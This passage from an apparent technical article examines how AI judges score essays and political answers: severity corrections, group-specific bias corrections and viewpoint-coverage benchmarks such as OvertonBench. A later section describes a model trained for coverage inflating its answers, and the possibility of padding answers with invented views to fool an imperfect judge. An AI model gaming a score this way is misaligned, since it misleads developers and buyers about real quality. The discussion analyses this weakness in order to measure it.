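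The harsh judge in an earlier example gave three essays 370, 460 and 520, while human markers gave them 500, 600 and 700. The table shows how three common corrections work when those essays are the anchors. The markers' average *h̄* is 600 and the judge's average *j̄* is 450. The standard deviations, *s*ₕ and *s*ⱼ, are 100 and about 75.

| Correction | Corrected score | Result for the three essays |
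|---|---|---|
| Offset | *j* + (*h̄* − *j̄*) | 520, 610, 670 |
| Linear | *h̄* + (*s*ₕ / *s*ⱼ)(*j* − *j̄*) | 494, 613, 693 |
| Equipercentile | The human score with the same percentile rank among the anchors | 500, 600, 700 |

The offset removes only severity. The linear correction also stretches a compressed scale by the same factor everywhere. The equipercentile correction can handle compression that is worse at one end. It looks perfect here only because the judge ranked the three essays in the same order as the markers did. With few anchors, it also carries chance features of the sample, such as one overgenerous mark, into every later score.

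### What anchors fixed in the essay audit

Sunkavalli tested all three corrections on the Portuguese essays 200 times, each time drawing a new set of anchors and checking the corrected scores on 400 other essays. In the table, error is the root-mean-square error in points out of 1,000, averaged over the judges. The last two columns show shares of all essays for Amazon's Nova Lite at a pass mark of 600. A false fail is an essay that passes by the human reference but fails by the judge's score.

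| Correction, with 100 anchors | Error | False fails | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

Ten anchors were enough for most of the improvement. The offset correction reduced the error to 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The difference between the offset and linear corrections is too small to be sure of.

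The error then stops falling because a correction based only on the score moves every essay with the same score by the same amount. It can't fix both errors when a judge overrates one essay and underrates another but gives them the same score. Some of the remaining error is in the human reference scores, so even a perfect judge wouldn't match them exactly.

Raising Nova Lite's scores passed most of the essays it had wrongly failed, but also passed some weak ones. The result was still wrong for 26% of the essays, and Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel should make pass/fail decisions alone. These false passes may matter more to a buyer of AI models than to a school. If a judge decides which models are neutral enough to buy, a false pass puts a biased model into use.

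A calibration is also valid only for the conditions in which the developer made it. Judges' severity shifted by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations between the Portuguese and English essays. Severity also varies with the prompt. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B scored school essays from 1 to 6. Its scores averaged 0.39 points below the human scores when the prompt gave only the scale, and 0.05 below when the prompt included the full rubric. Correcting the full-rubric scores with the offset measured on the scale-only prompt would make the judge about a third of a point too lenient.

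Kucia and colleagues also calculated how many human-scored essays are needed to detect a judge's bias. Very small samples were often enough for grammar and conventions, where the judges were much too harsh. Content and organisation typically needed far more. Balance in a political answer is probably more like organisation than grammar, so ten human-scored answers are unlikely to be enough.

### A 20-essay check for version changes

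The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made a school's essays seem 133 points worse. Calibrating each version on 100 anchors reduced that false drop to 0.1 points on average, although a single recalibration could easily be off by 10 points in either direction.

The developer first has to notice the change. Sunkavalli's check has the old and new versions score the same 20 essays and compares each essay's two scores with a paired t-test. It caught four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of runs. The score differences between versions had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points across essays, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 11 to 23 points. That is small enough to make a 133-point shift clear, but reliably detecting the 19-point shift from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 took about 100 essays.

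The check compares scores from the old and new versions of the judge, so it needs no human scores. The old version can become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when the provider withdrew it partway through the audit, so a developer should score the 20 essays with the current version before any update arrives. With 20 essays, monitoring weighted kappa instead would have detected the 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it would not have shown whether scores had risen or fallen.

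A political version of the check should include both left-wing and right-wing answers and compare how each group's scores shift, because an update that raised the left's scores by 20 points and lowered the right's by 20 would leave the overall average unchanged.

### A separate correction for each side

A single offset measured on a mix of left-leaning and right-leaning answers does not remove the judge's political bias, so scores on a scale need a separate offset for each side.

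Yes-or-no verdicts make the problem worse, because the usual correction can enlarge a false gap between the sides. Suppose a judge labels each answer as biased or fair. Its sensitivity *q*₁ is the share of biased answers it flags, and its specificity *q*₀ is the share of fair answers it clears. If the true rate of biased answers is *θ*, the judge flags

*p* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

The first part is the biased answers it catches and the second is the fair ones it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

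*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges and uses human labels to estimate the two error rates.

In the invented example below, a fifth of the answers on each side are biased. The judge misses more of the left's biased answers and wrongly flags more of the right's fair ones.

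| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of biased answers | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | .8 | .9 |
| Specificity | .9 | .8 |
| Rate the judge reports | 24% | 34% |
| After a pooled correction | 13% | 27% |
| After a correction for each side | 20% | 20% |

The pooled correction uses the average of the two sides' rates, .85 for both sensitivity and specificity. For the left it gives (.24 + .85 − 1) / .70 = .13, and for the right (.34 + .85 − 1) / .70 = .27. Dividing by .70 widens the false gap from 10 points to 14. The side-specific correction gives (.24 + .9 − 1) / .70 = .20 for the left and (.34 + .8 − 1) / .70 = .20 for the right.

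Unequal error rates are a realistic worry. Sakhawat and colleagues found that the models they tested recognised far-left news articles much more often than far-right ones, though labelling an article's slant is a different task from flagging a biased answer.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which correcting two models' scores with the same error rates made the comparison worse. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions that had an answer key, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. Correcting each model with its own error rates avoided this error, but the interval ran from 64 points behind Qwen to 53 points ahead.

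The cause is the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For Gemma's answers it was 0.09, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about 11. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing *J* for each group, the difference between the groups, and the sensitivity and specificity used to calculate *J*.

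Fiedler compared models, but the formula applies to any two groups of answers, including political sides. In the invented example, *J* is .7 for both the left and the right, so a developer who checked only the difference in *J* would wrongly conclude that one correction was safe for both. The developer would find the problem by comparing the two sides' sensitivities and specificities separately.

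A buyer can use the same error rates to set a pass mark for a model. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the highest true failure rate the buyer will accept and works out what the judge would report at that rate. If the limit is 20% biased answers, the judge in the example would flag 24% of answers to the left and 34% of answers to the right. A buyer who applied 24% to both sides would reject a model for its answers to the right even when they were no more biased than its answers to the left.

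Feng and colleagues then lower the threshold to allow for uncertainty in the estimates, which caps the risk of approving a model that should fail. With 10,000 judged answers per side, 800 human labels per side and a 5% risk, the thresholds become 22% for the left and 32% for the right. If the judge is too inaccurate, testing on the human labels alone is more likely to identify a good model.

### Adding the human-minus-judge difference

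Another method skips sensitivity and specificity altogether, so it also works for scores from 1 to 5. For each side,

calibrated mean = judge's mean over all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labelled answers.

Suppose a judge gives the left's answers 3.4 on average and the right's 3.1. On a labelled sample, human raters score the left's answers 0.2 higher than the judge does and the right's 0.5 higher. Adding these differences to the judge's averages gives both sides a calibrated mean of 3.6, so the left's 0.3-point lead disappears.

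Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It needs a labelled sample drawn at random from each side's answers. If the developer sends people only cases where the judges disagreed, the average difference for those cases may not hold for the rest.

The number of labels depends on how much the human-minus-judge difference varies from answer to answer. If its standard deviation is 1 point and people score *m* answers per side, each side's average difference has a standard error of 1 / √*m*. The gap between the two sides has a standard error of √(2 / *m*). For a standard error of .05,

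*m* = 2 / .05² = 800.

That takes 800 human scores per side, or 1,600 in all, and gives a 95% confidence interval of about a tenth of a point either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many scores. The judge's mean adds little uncertainty if the judge has scored many thousands of answers.

This method saves no human work when the judge's scores correlate poorly with human scores. If the two sets of scores have the same standard deviation *s* and correlate at *r*, their difference has variance 2*s*²(1 − *r*). At *r* = .5 this equals *s*², the variance of the human scores themselves, so the developer could get an estimate at least as precise by averaging the 1,600 human scores alone. The correlations in the essay audit were all close to .5.

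A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge less weight when it predicts the human scores badly:

calibrated mean = human mean on the labelled answers + *λ* × (judge's mean over the unlabelled answers − judge's mean on the labelled ones).

When *λ* is 0, the judge has no influence. If the developer picks the best *λ* and the judge has scored far more answers than people have, the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction *r*², which is a quarter when the correlation *r* is .5 and about half when it is .7.

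Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for yes-or-no labels. They proved that in large samples the plain difference method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing, and that the tuned version is the most precise. They also tested the methods by estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Human labels covered a tenth of the votes, or 41 to 49 per comparison.

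| Method | Width of the 90% confidence interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned difference | 27 to 30 |
| Plain difference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 76 to 96 |

For three of the six pairings of judge and comparison, the uncorrected judge's interval almost never contained the true figure across 1,000 random splits of the data. The corrected intervals usually contained it, but even the best of them is too wide to show which model people prefer when the vote is close, because fifty labels are far too few whichever formula the developer uses.

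The number of topics limits precision too. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) summarises AI 800-3, a guide from the US standards institute that distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to judges, though the guide isn't about them. Suppose a judge's lean varies between topics with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the 1,600 human scores cover 20 topics. The average lean on those topics may be known to within a tenth of a point, but as an estimate for political questions in general it has a standard error of at least 0.3 / √20, or 0.07, however many more answers people score on the same topics. Covering 100 topics would reduce that minimum to 0.03.

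### Which people set the reference

Human scores also contain rater effects. If the harshest rater scores most of the right's anchors, calibration lowers the judge's scores for the right. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) proposes first applying models like the facet model to the human labels. This corrects for general severity, provided that shared answers link the raters.

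Calibration against human raters doesn't settle political disagreements. If conservative raters score right-leaning answers higher than progressive raters do, the difference appears in the facet model as an interaction between the rater and the answer's political side. Someone still has to decide whether to treat that interaction as an error or as a legitimate difference in values.

Tests of whether a model can replace human raters have the same problem. Calderon, Reichart and Dror's alternative annotator test (2025) leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely that person and the model each match the remaining people. On a mostly progressive panel, a model with progressive tastes would match the others better than a conservative member would.

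Balancing the panel by party doesn't fully solve this. If five raters give an answer a 4 and five give it a 3, a judge that gives it a 3.5 is half a point from every rater. Each rater matches four of the other nine and is a full point from the other five, an average distance of 0.56 points. The judge is therefore closer to the human raters, on average, than any of them is to the others, even though none of them gave the answer a 3.5.

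The largest body of evidence on how the public sees AI answers comes from Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 assessments of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents compared two anonymous answers at a time. Grimmer explained in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they said whether one, both or neither was biased, and in which direction.

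*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on the direction of the slant. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven.

Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a later round from late summer 2025. Republicans again saw the most slant, while Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in only three of five major models. Each party's supporters rated answers slanted their own way higher than other people did, but Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant.

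For calibration, the parties' agreement on the direction of slant is more useful than any single estimate of its size. A developer correcting a judge that rated these answers as neutral would shift its ratings in the same direction using either party's ratings, and only the size of the shift would depend on which party's were used.

Calibrating a judge to perceived slant is still risky. Hall accepts that people may see slant in a correct answer and none in a wrong one. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less slant, and the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "careful". The judge could therefore learn to reward vague answers like those that GPT-5 sometimes passed and Claude failed in Anthropic's test.

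The models in the main study date from early 2025. The Washington Post has since tested six newer chatbots, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. But the test limited answers to 30 words. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* repeated the test for ChatGPT without that limit and found that the share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62%, and to 34% without any of the test's standing instructions. Human ratings of 30-word answers would therefore be a poor basis for calibrating a judge that grades long ones.

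Identities other than party also affect ratings, as the hate-speech research on raters' own groups showed. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups annotators by patterns in their labels instead of choosing the groups in advance. It then scores each text separately for the severity of its racism on each group's own scale. On a political rubric, this method could show that the main split over rent caps is between tenants and owners, which a panel balanced only by party might miss.

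### Does calibration import the raters' politics?

It does, as the invented scores below illustrate. Democratic and Republican raters have scored one answer in favour of rent caps and one against.

| Human reference | Answer for caps | Answer against caps | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic raters | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 in favour of caps |
| Republican raters | 3.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 against |
| Panel, 70% Democratic | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.3 in favour of caps |
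| Panel, half from each party | 3.5 | 3.5 | none |

A judge calibrated to the raters in any row takes on their view of the two answers. This can easily happen by accident, as in the third row, because a developer who recruits raters without asking about party may never learn that the panel is 70% Democratic. Skipping calibration doesn't avoid the problem, because the judge then keeps whatever standard its training gave it. No one chose that standard for this purpose or can say what it is. Calibration at least lets the developer say whose standard the scores follow.

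A party-balanced panel gives a single number that doesn't depend on how many raters from each party happened to be recruited. But giving two parties equal weight is a political choice, and it leaves out independents and everyone outside the United States. The average of 3.5 also hides a one-point disagreement about the first answer. Balance can do harm on matters of fact, because if one party's raters believe a false figure for the number of rent-capped flats, the panel's average moves halfway towards their mistake. Facts that anyone can look up should be scored against the record instead.

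Publishing a separate score for each group shows how much they disagree. A buyer who needs one decision could require a model to reach the pass mark with both groups. That may be less demanding than it sounds, because people in all three political groups in Hall's account preferred answers without a slant. The main drawback is the cost of collecting 3,200 scores instead of 1,600 to reach the precision calculated above with two groups of raters.

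The third option is a declared standard in the form of a written rubric that lists what an answer must contain. Raters then check whether the answer explains that rent caps might discourage building and that they keep current tenants in their homes. Specific items leave less room for raters' own preferences, as Quinn's experiment suggested, and both sides can dispute the choice of items before anyone scores a model.

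A declared standard seems the best default, with separate scores from Democratic and Republican raters as a check on it. If both groups apply an item to the same answers and largely agree, the developer can calibrate the judge to their combined scores for that item. If they don't, the developer should reword the item, and if that fails, publish both groups' scores. A party-balanced average is a fallback for buyers who insist on one number, and the developer should report it with the gap between the two groups' scores.

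## How far scores for viewpoint coverage can be trusted

To measure viewpoint coverage, researchers find out which views the public holds on a question. The score is the share of those views whose holders feel that the answer represents them. With a written rubric, by contrast, someone has to choose what the answer must contain.

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this idea into a formula and a test called OvertonBench. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society treats as reasonable. For one question,

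coverage = viewpoints the answer covers / all viewpoints people hold on the question.

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. This version counts every viewpoint equally, however few people hold it. The weighted version counts people instead:

weighted coverage = share of people whose viewpoint the answer covers.

One question asked whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and the researchers found six viewpoints. About 61% of people wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted some regulation but affirmed gun rights. An answer that covers only these two viewpoints scores 2/6 = .33 unweighted and .61 + .05 = .66 weighted. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores, and the other seven models scored 0 on both.

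The two versions can differ much more than this. On gay conversion therapy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two of 13 viewpoints, but 82% of people held one of those two, so it scored .15 unweighted and .82 weighted. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1 covered four of nine viewpoints, but only 7% of people held them, so it scored .44 unweighted and .07 weighted.

### What the human study measured

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 Americans to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. The study used 60 questions. The 15 political questions came from the perceived-slant study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The other 45, on subjects such as family, work and religion, came from PRISM, a collection of questions from people in many countries.

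Each participant answered three questions. For each, they wrote a short statement of their view, then rated eight models' answers from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants. An algorithm grouped people who had voted alike, and the researchers treated each group as a viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4.

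The models' scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from .35 for Gemma 3 27B to just over .41 for DeepSeek V3. Even if a viewpoint counted as covered whenever any of the eight models covered it, the score would be only .69. The ranking depended on the subject. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last, but on the other 45, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last.

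A clear advantage of grouping people by their votes is that participants decide for themselves whose views they share, so no AI judge has to sort them. The groups also seem to reflect real differences, since people approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. But 49% is high enough to show that many viewpoints overlap, and the score is the number of viewpoints an answer covers divided by the total number. If the algorithm had split the gun-control opinions into eight groups instead of six, an answer that covered two of them would have scored .25 instead of .33.

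Some of the groups are also tiny. The published shares imply that the algorithm sorted 59 people into 19 viewpoints on firing government workers. DeepSeek V3 covered four of these viewpoints, held by 38 people. The other 21 people were spread over 15 viewpoints, so at least nine viewpoints had only one person each. In the unweighted score, that one person's rating counts as much as the average rating from the largest group.

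The rule for counting a viewpoint as covered is also stricter than the definition behind it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a viewpoint as covered if most of its holders feel represented. If five holders rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, three of them feel fully represented, but the average of 3.8 is too low for the viewpoint to count as covered.

### How the cutoff magnifies severity

A cutoff can turn a small difference in severity into a large difference in coverage. In the invented example below, two AI judges predict the ratings of three groups of people. One judge is 0.3 points too harsh and the other is 0.2 points too lenient.

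| | Human ratings | Harsh judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Group 2 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Group 3 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Coverage | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

The two judges are only half a point apart on a 5-point scale, but one reports no coverage and the other reports full coverage.

With a cutoff, a judge that is equally harsh to every model can still change their ranking. Suppose a second model's answer gets 2.0, 4.5 and 4.6 from the same three groups. Its coverage is 2/3 by the human ratings and by both judges, because none of its averages is close to the cutoff of 4. The two models tie by the human ratings, but the harsh judge ranks the second model higher and the lenient judge ranks the first higher.

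A judge that is 0.2 points too lenient has the same effect as a cutoff that is 0.2 points lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reran their rankings with cutoffs from 3.6 to 3.9, so their results also show what a lenient judge would do. The top three models stayed the same over the full set of questions. Typically, about five of the 28 pairs of models switched order relative to the original ranking (a Kendall's tau of .64). Poole-Dayan and colleagues call the rankings highly robust, which seems generous. They did not try a cutoff above 4, so the analysis doesn't show what a harsh judge would do.

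### What the automated judge adds

Repeating a study of 1,208 people for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could predict the ratings on the 15 political questions. The judge used a person's statement and their ratings of seven models' answers to predict how they would rate the eighth model's answer.

| Method | Average error, in points |
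|---|---|
| AI judge | .66 |
| The person's average rating of the other seven answers | .70 |
| The person's rating of the most similar other answer | .72 |

The judge is only .04 points more accurate than a simple average on a 5-point scale. Most of its accuracy seems to come from the ratings it is given. In a pilot test on 250 ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 1.05 points when it was given only the person's statement, .59 when it was given only their other ratings, and .64 when it was given both.

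The judge is therefore best suited to scoring a new model on questions where people have already rated other answers. For a new question, the developer would have no ratings and at most a set of written statements. An error of about a point is large when the difference between 3.8 and 4.1 decides whether a viewpoint counts.

The judge's random errors matter most in the smallest groups, where there are few predictions to average.

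Poole-Dayan and colleagues also checked whether the judge was less accurate for some people than for others. They detected no difference by sex or ethnicity. The size of the error differed by political party (*p* = .004), but party explained only 0.15% of the variation in errors.

That is reassuring about accuracy but doesn't rule out a partisan lean, because the test ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose a Democratic group's true average is 4.1 and the judge predicts 3.9, while a Republican group's true average is 3.9 and the judge predicts 4.1. The error is 0.2 points for both parties, and coverage is 1/2 whether it is computed from the true averages or the predictions, but the judge credits the answer with covering the wrong party's viewpoint. A developer can reveal such a lean by publishing the average signed error (prediction minus rating) for each party.

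### Where the correlation of .88 comes from

The study's main evidence for the judge is a rank correlation of .88 between the judge's OvertonScores and the human ones. On their project page, Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that developers can evaluate models without repeated human studies.

The figure is an average over eight comparisons. In each one, the researchers replaced the human ratings of a single model with the judge's predictions and kept the human ratings of the other seven. They then correlated the resulting ranking with the one based only on human ratings. Since seven of the eight models have the same ratings in both rankings, the correlation will be high almost regardless of how good the judge is.

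A judge that put the replaced model in a random place would average .84. If a model moves *d* places, *d* other models each move one place, so the squared rank differences add up to *d*² + *d*. With eight models and random places, this sum averages 13.1, and the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × 13.1 / (8 × 63) = .84.

A judge that gave every model the same middling score would have an even higher average correlation, .94, because the replaced model would always rank fourth or fifth, at most three places from its human rank. A correlation of .88 is therefore very weak evidence that the judge can rank models.

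A developer who wants to replace the human study would have the judge score every model, so the relevant test is to rank all eight models by the judge's scores and compare that ranking with the human one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues publish both sets of scores for the political questions, so anyone can make this comparison.

| Model | Human score | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
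| o4-mini | .358 | .299 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | .309 | .262 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .289 | .226 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .282 | .292 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | .268 | .197 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .261 | .254 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | .226 | .329 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .219 | .224 | 8 | 7 |

The squared rank differences add up to 62, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 62 / (8 × 63), or about .26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first.

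The .26 is calculated from the published scores and does not appear in the paper. It is consistent with the .88, because replacing one model at a time in this table gives an average of about .89.

The judge may still be useful despite the correlation of .26, because most differences between the models are small. The models people ranked second to sixth are within .05 of one another, and only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed significantly from the average. A second human study might well rank the middle models differently, so no judge could be expected to match the first study's ranking exactly. Eight models are also too few for a precise correlation, and leaving out Claude alone raises it to .68. But the error on Claude is serious, because the judge raised its score by .10 and human scores span only .14.

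Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest using the judge as a first filter, then running a human study on the models that pass. The table gives some support for this more modest use. A developer who kept the judge's top four models would keep three of the four that people ranked highest, compared with two expected by chance. The developer would keep Claude instead of Llama 3.3.

The same paper has the judge score three newer models and lists them alongside the original eight. o4-mini comes first with .362, followed by Grok 4 with .348 and GPT-5.1 with .327. But the figure for each of the original eight is exactly .004 above that model's human score in the table, so these eight figures almost certainly come from human ratings. If so, the list compares human scores for the original eight with AI scores for the three newer models. On the judge's scores alone, o4-mini gets only about .30, below both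 Grok 4 and GPT-5.1. The list therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that o4-mini remains the most pluralistic model.

### Counting claims instead of asking people

Another way to measure coverage is to check an answer against a list of claims. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* with PluralEval, which splits Reddit comments into single, non-overlapping claims and measures how many of them a model's answer covers. They found that coverage fell when users revealed their own beliefs, so a model may look more pluralistic in a test with neutral prompts than in conversation with someone who has stated an opinion.

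A list of claims is easier to check than a set of ratings. A reader can see that an answer on rent caps left out landlords' repair costs, whereas an average rating of 3.8 doesn't show what was missing. A developer can also add a new question without asking anyone to rate answers. But an answer can mention a claim so briefly or dismissively that the people who believe it don't feel represented.

This problem came up in the paper's public reviews. Mundada and colleagues told the reviewers that they had run a human check of the claim matching and that their findings held up. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, still asked them to validate the matching and to provide evidence that higher scores correspond to what people perceive as pluralism. One reviewer objected that the method mostly ignores how common each view is and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues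 agreed to describe their results as specific to Reddit.

Claim matching also requires a judge to recognise when two passages make the same point. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *PERSPECTRA*, using 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debating site Kialo. They had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments, then joined several rewrites into one text and asked 12 models how many different opinions it contained. The best model gave the exact number 36% of the time, compared with 44% for people.

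Models tended to count too many opinions. On the 47 texts that every model got wrong, 71.5% of the answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. In one text, eight passages expressed only four opinions, and four of the passages made versions of the same argument, that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. A judge that overcounts in this way would give a higher coverage score to an answer that restates the same opinion.

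The 71.5% covers only the hardest texts, so it doesn't show how often models overcount in general. People weren't much better at the task. Their average error was 1.01 opinions, slightly larger than the errors of the best two models. The models are also old now, with GPT-4o among the strongest.

Nie and colleagues also had models match a rewritten argument to the original opinion. Qwen3 8B chose the right side of the debate 92% of the time but the right opinion only 84%. For instance, models confused the claim that trophy hunting helps conservation with the claim that it benefits local communities. Zhu's judge of science answers similarly confused related points.

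### A changed question to the judge

A coverage score also depends on what the judge is asked. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to include more viewpoints in their answers and tested them on OvertonBench's questions. They changed the judge's prompt because they thought the original favoured answers that take one side. Under the original prompt, the judge assesses how well the whole answer represents a person's view, while under the new one it assesses whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches that view.

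Suppose an answer on rent caps argues for them in one paragraph and against them in the next. A tenant who supports caps might rate it 3 on the original question, because half of the answer opposes caps. On the new question, the same tenant should rate it 4 or 5. If opponents of caps respond the same way, the answer's coverage is 0 under the original question and 1 under the new one.

Participants rated how far an answer represented their perspective, and some may have marked an answer down for also presenting views they reject. This could help explain why seven of the eight models failed to represent any viewpoint on gun control. If some did, OvertonBench's human scores partly measure agreement with the answer, and a perfectly balanced answer might never score 1.

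The new question seems closer to the idea of coverage. However, the human raters in OvertonBench answered the original question, so their ratings can't show whether the judge is accurate on the new one. Fu, Son and Bogunovic acknowledge that the change redefines what the test measures, and they call their version an adjusted setting.

They also used a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and gave it only each person's written statement, without their ratings of other answers. In the earlier pilot test, that judge's error with the statement alone was .94 points. Under the new method, GPT-5.4 scored .441 when prompted to discuss several perspectives, and the trained version of Qwen3 8B scored .428. These scores can't meaningfully be compared with DeepSeek V3's lower score in the human study, because the question, the judge and the information given to the judge all changed.

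### Credit for views that nobody holds

Coverage measures how many of the views on a list an answer includes, with no penalty for including anything else. A model can therefore add invented views without lowering its score, and an imperfect judge may raise the score by mistaking some of them for views on the list.

An answer can raise its coverage score by including views that nobody holds. Suppose people hold ten views on rent caps and an answer covers four of them, so its coverage is .40. The model then adds ten invented views. If the judge has a 5% chance of mistaking each invented view for any given missing view, it has a 40% chance (1 − .95¹⁰) of wrongly crediting that missing view. On average, it credits 2.4 of the six missing views, and coverage rises to .64 even though the answer still covers only four views that people hold.

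Training makes invented views more likely because it rewards whatever raises the score. When Fu, Son and Bogunovic rewarded a model for coverage but not for making each perspective different, its answers kept getting longer, which they interpret as the model inflating its output to gain coverage. Adding a reward for distinct perspectives stopped the growth, but it doesn't prevent invented views, because they can be as distinct as real ones.

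The list may also contain views that nobody holds. The training data came from a collection of machine-written perspectives that people had reviewed. For about a tenth of the situations in the final dataset, the researchers had another model write extra perspectives to bring the total to five, and people checked and edited them. A reviewer can confirm that a perspective makes sense without knowing whether anyone believes it. If the list does contain invented views, a model can raise its coverage score by including them.

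*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, warns that a diverse answer can include viewpoints that the relevant population doesn't support. A developer can check for this by also reporting precision, the share of an answer's views that people actually hold. The longer answer in the rent-cap example contains four real views and ten invented ones, so its precision is 29%.

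Coverage also ignores how much space each view gets. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared book reviews by people and by models. Across many reviews, some models came close to covering the full range of perspectives, but rarer perspectives appeared much less often than in the human reviews. Conversely, a single political answer that gives a fringe theory three paragraphs and the majority's view one sentence may get a full coverage score, even in the weighted version, if holders of both views feel represented.

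### Coverage is different from neutrality

A neutral answer can have low coverage. The vague responses that GPT-5 sometimes passed in Anthropic's test may not look biased, but they contain neither side's arguments. An answer with high coverage can also look biased. If people hold four different views in favour of caps and one against, an answer that represents all five has full coverage, but a reader may well think it is slanted because most of its arguments favour caps.

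Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared viewpoint coverage with the perceived-slant ratings for seven models and 15 questions that appeared in both studies. Coverage and perceived neutrality had a correlation of −.41, so the models that covered more viewpoints tended to look more slanted. For example, o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions but ranked as the second most slanted model in the perceived-slant study.

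The correlation of −.41 between coverage and neutrality scores has been described as a potential trade-off, but seven models are too few to establish one. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −.89 to .50, so the true relationship could be positive. The comparison still gives a reason to measure coverage and neutrality separately, because a buyer can't assume that a model with a high score on one will do well on the other.

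The developers' own tests also don't count how many of the public's views an answer represents. Anthropic's "opposing perspectives" measure checks whether an answer acknowledges the other side, and OpenAI's "asymmetric coverage" checks for one-sided emphasis.

### What a published score should report

A coverage score means little unless readers know which views it was measured against. Wu and Bodhwani argue that any claim about pluralism must state whose preferences define success. Only four works on viewpoint coverage met their criteria, and all four used a whole population rather than comparing countries or subgroups. A score based on Americans' views in 2025 may not apply to Canada, or to the United States after an election has changed the debate.

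The table lists what a reader needs before relying on a score.

| What to report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
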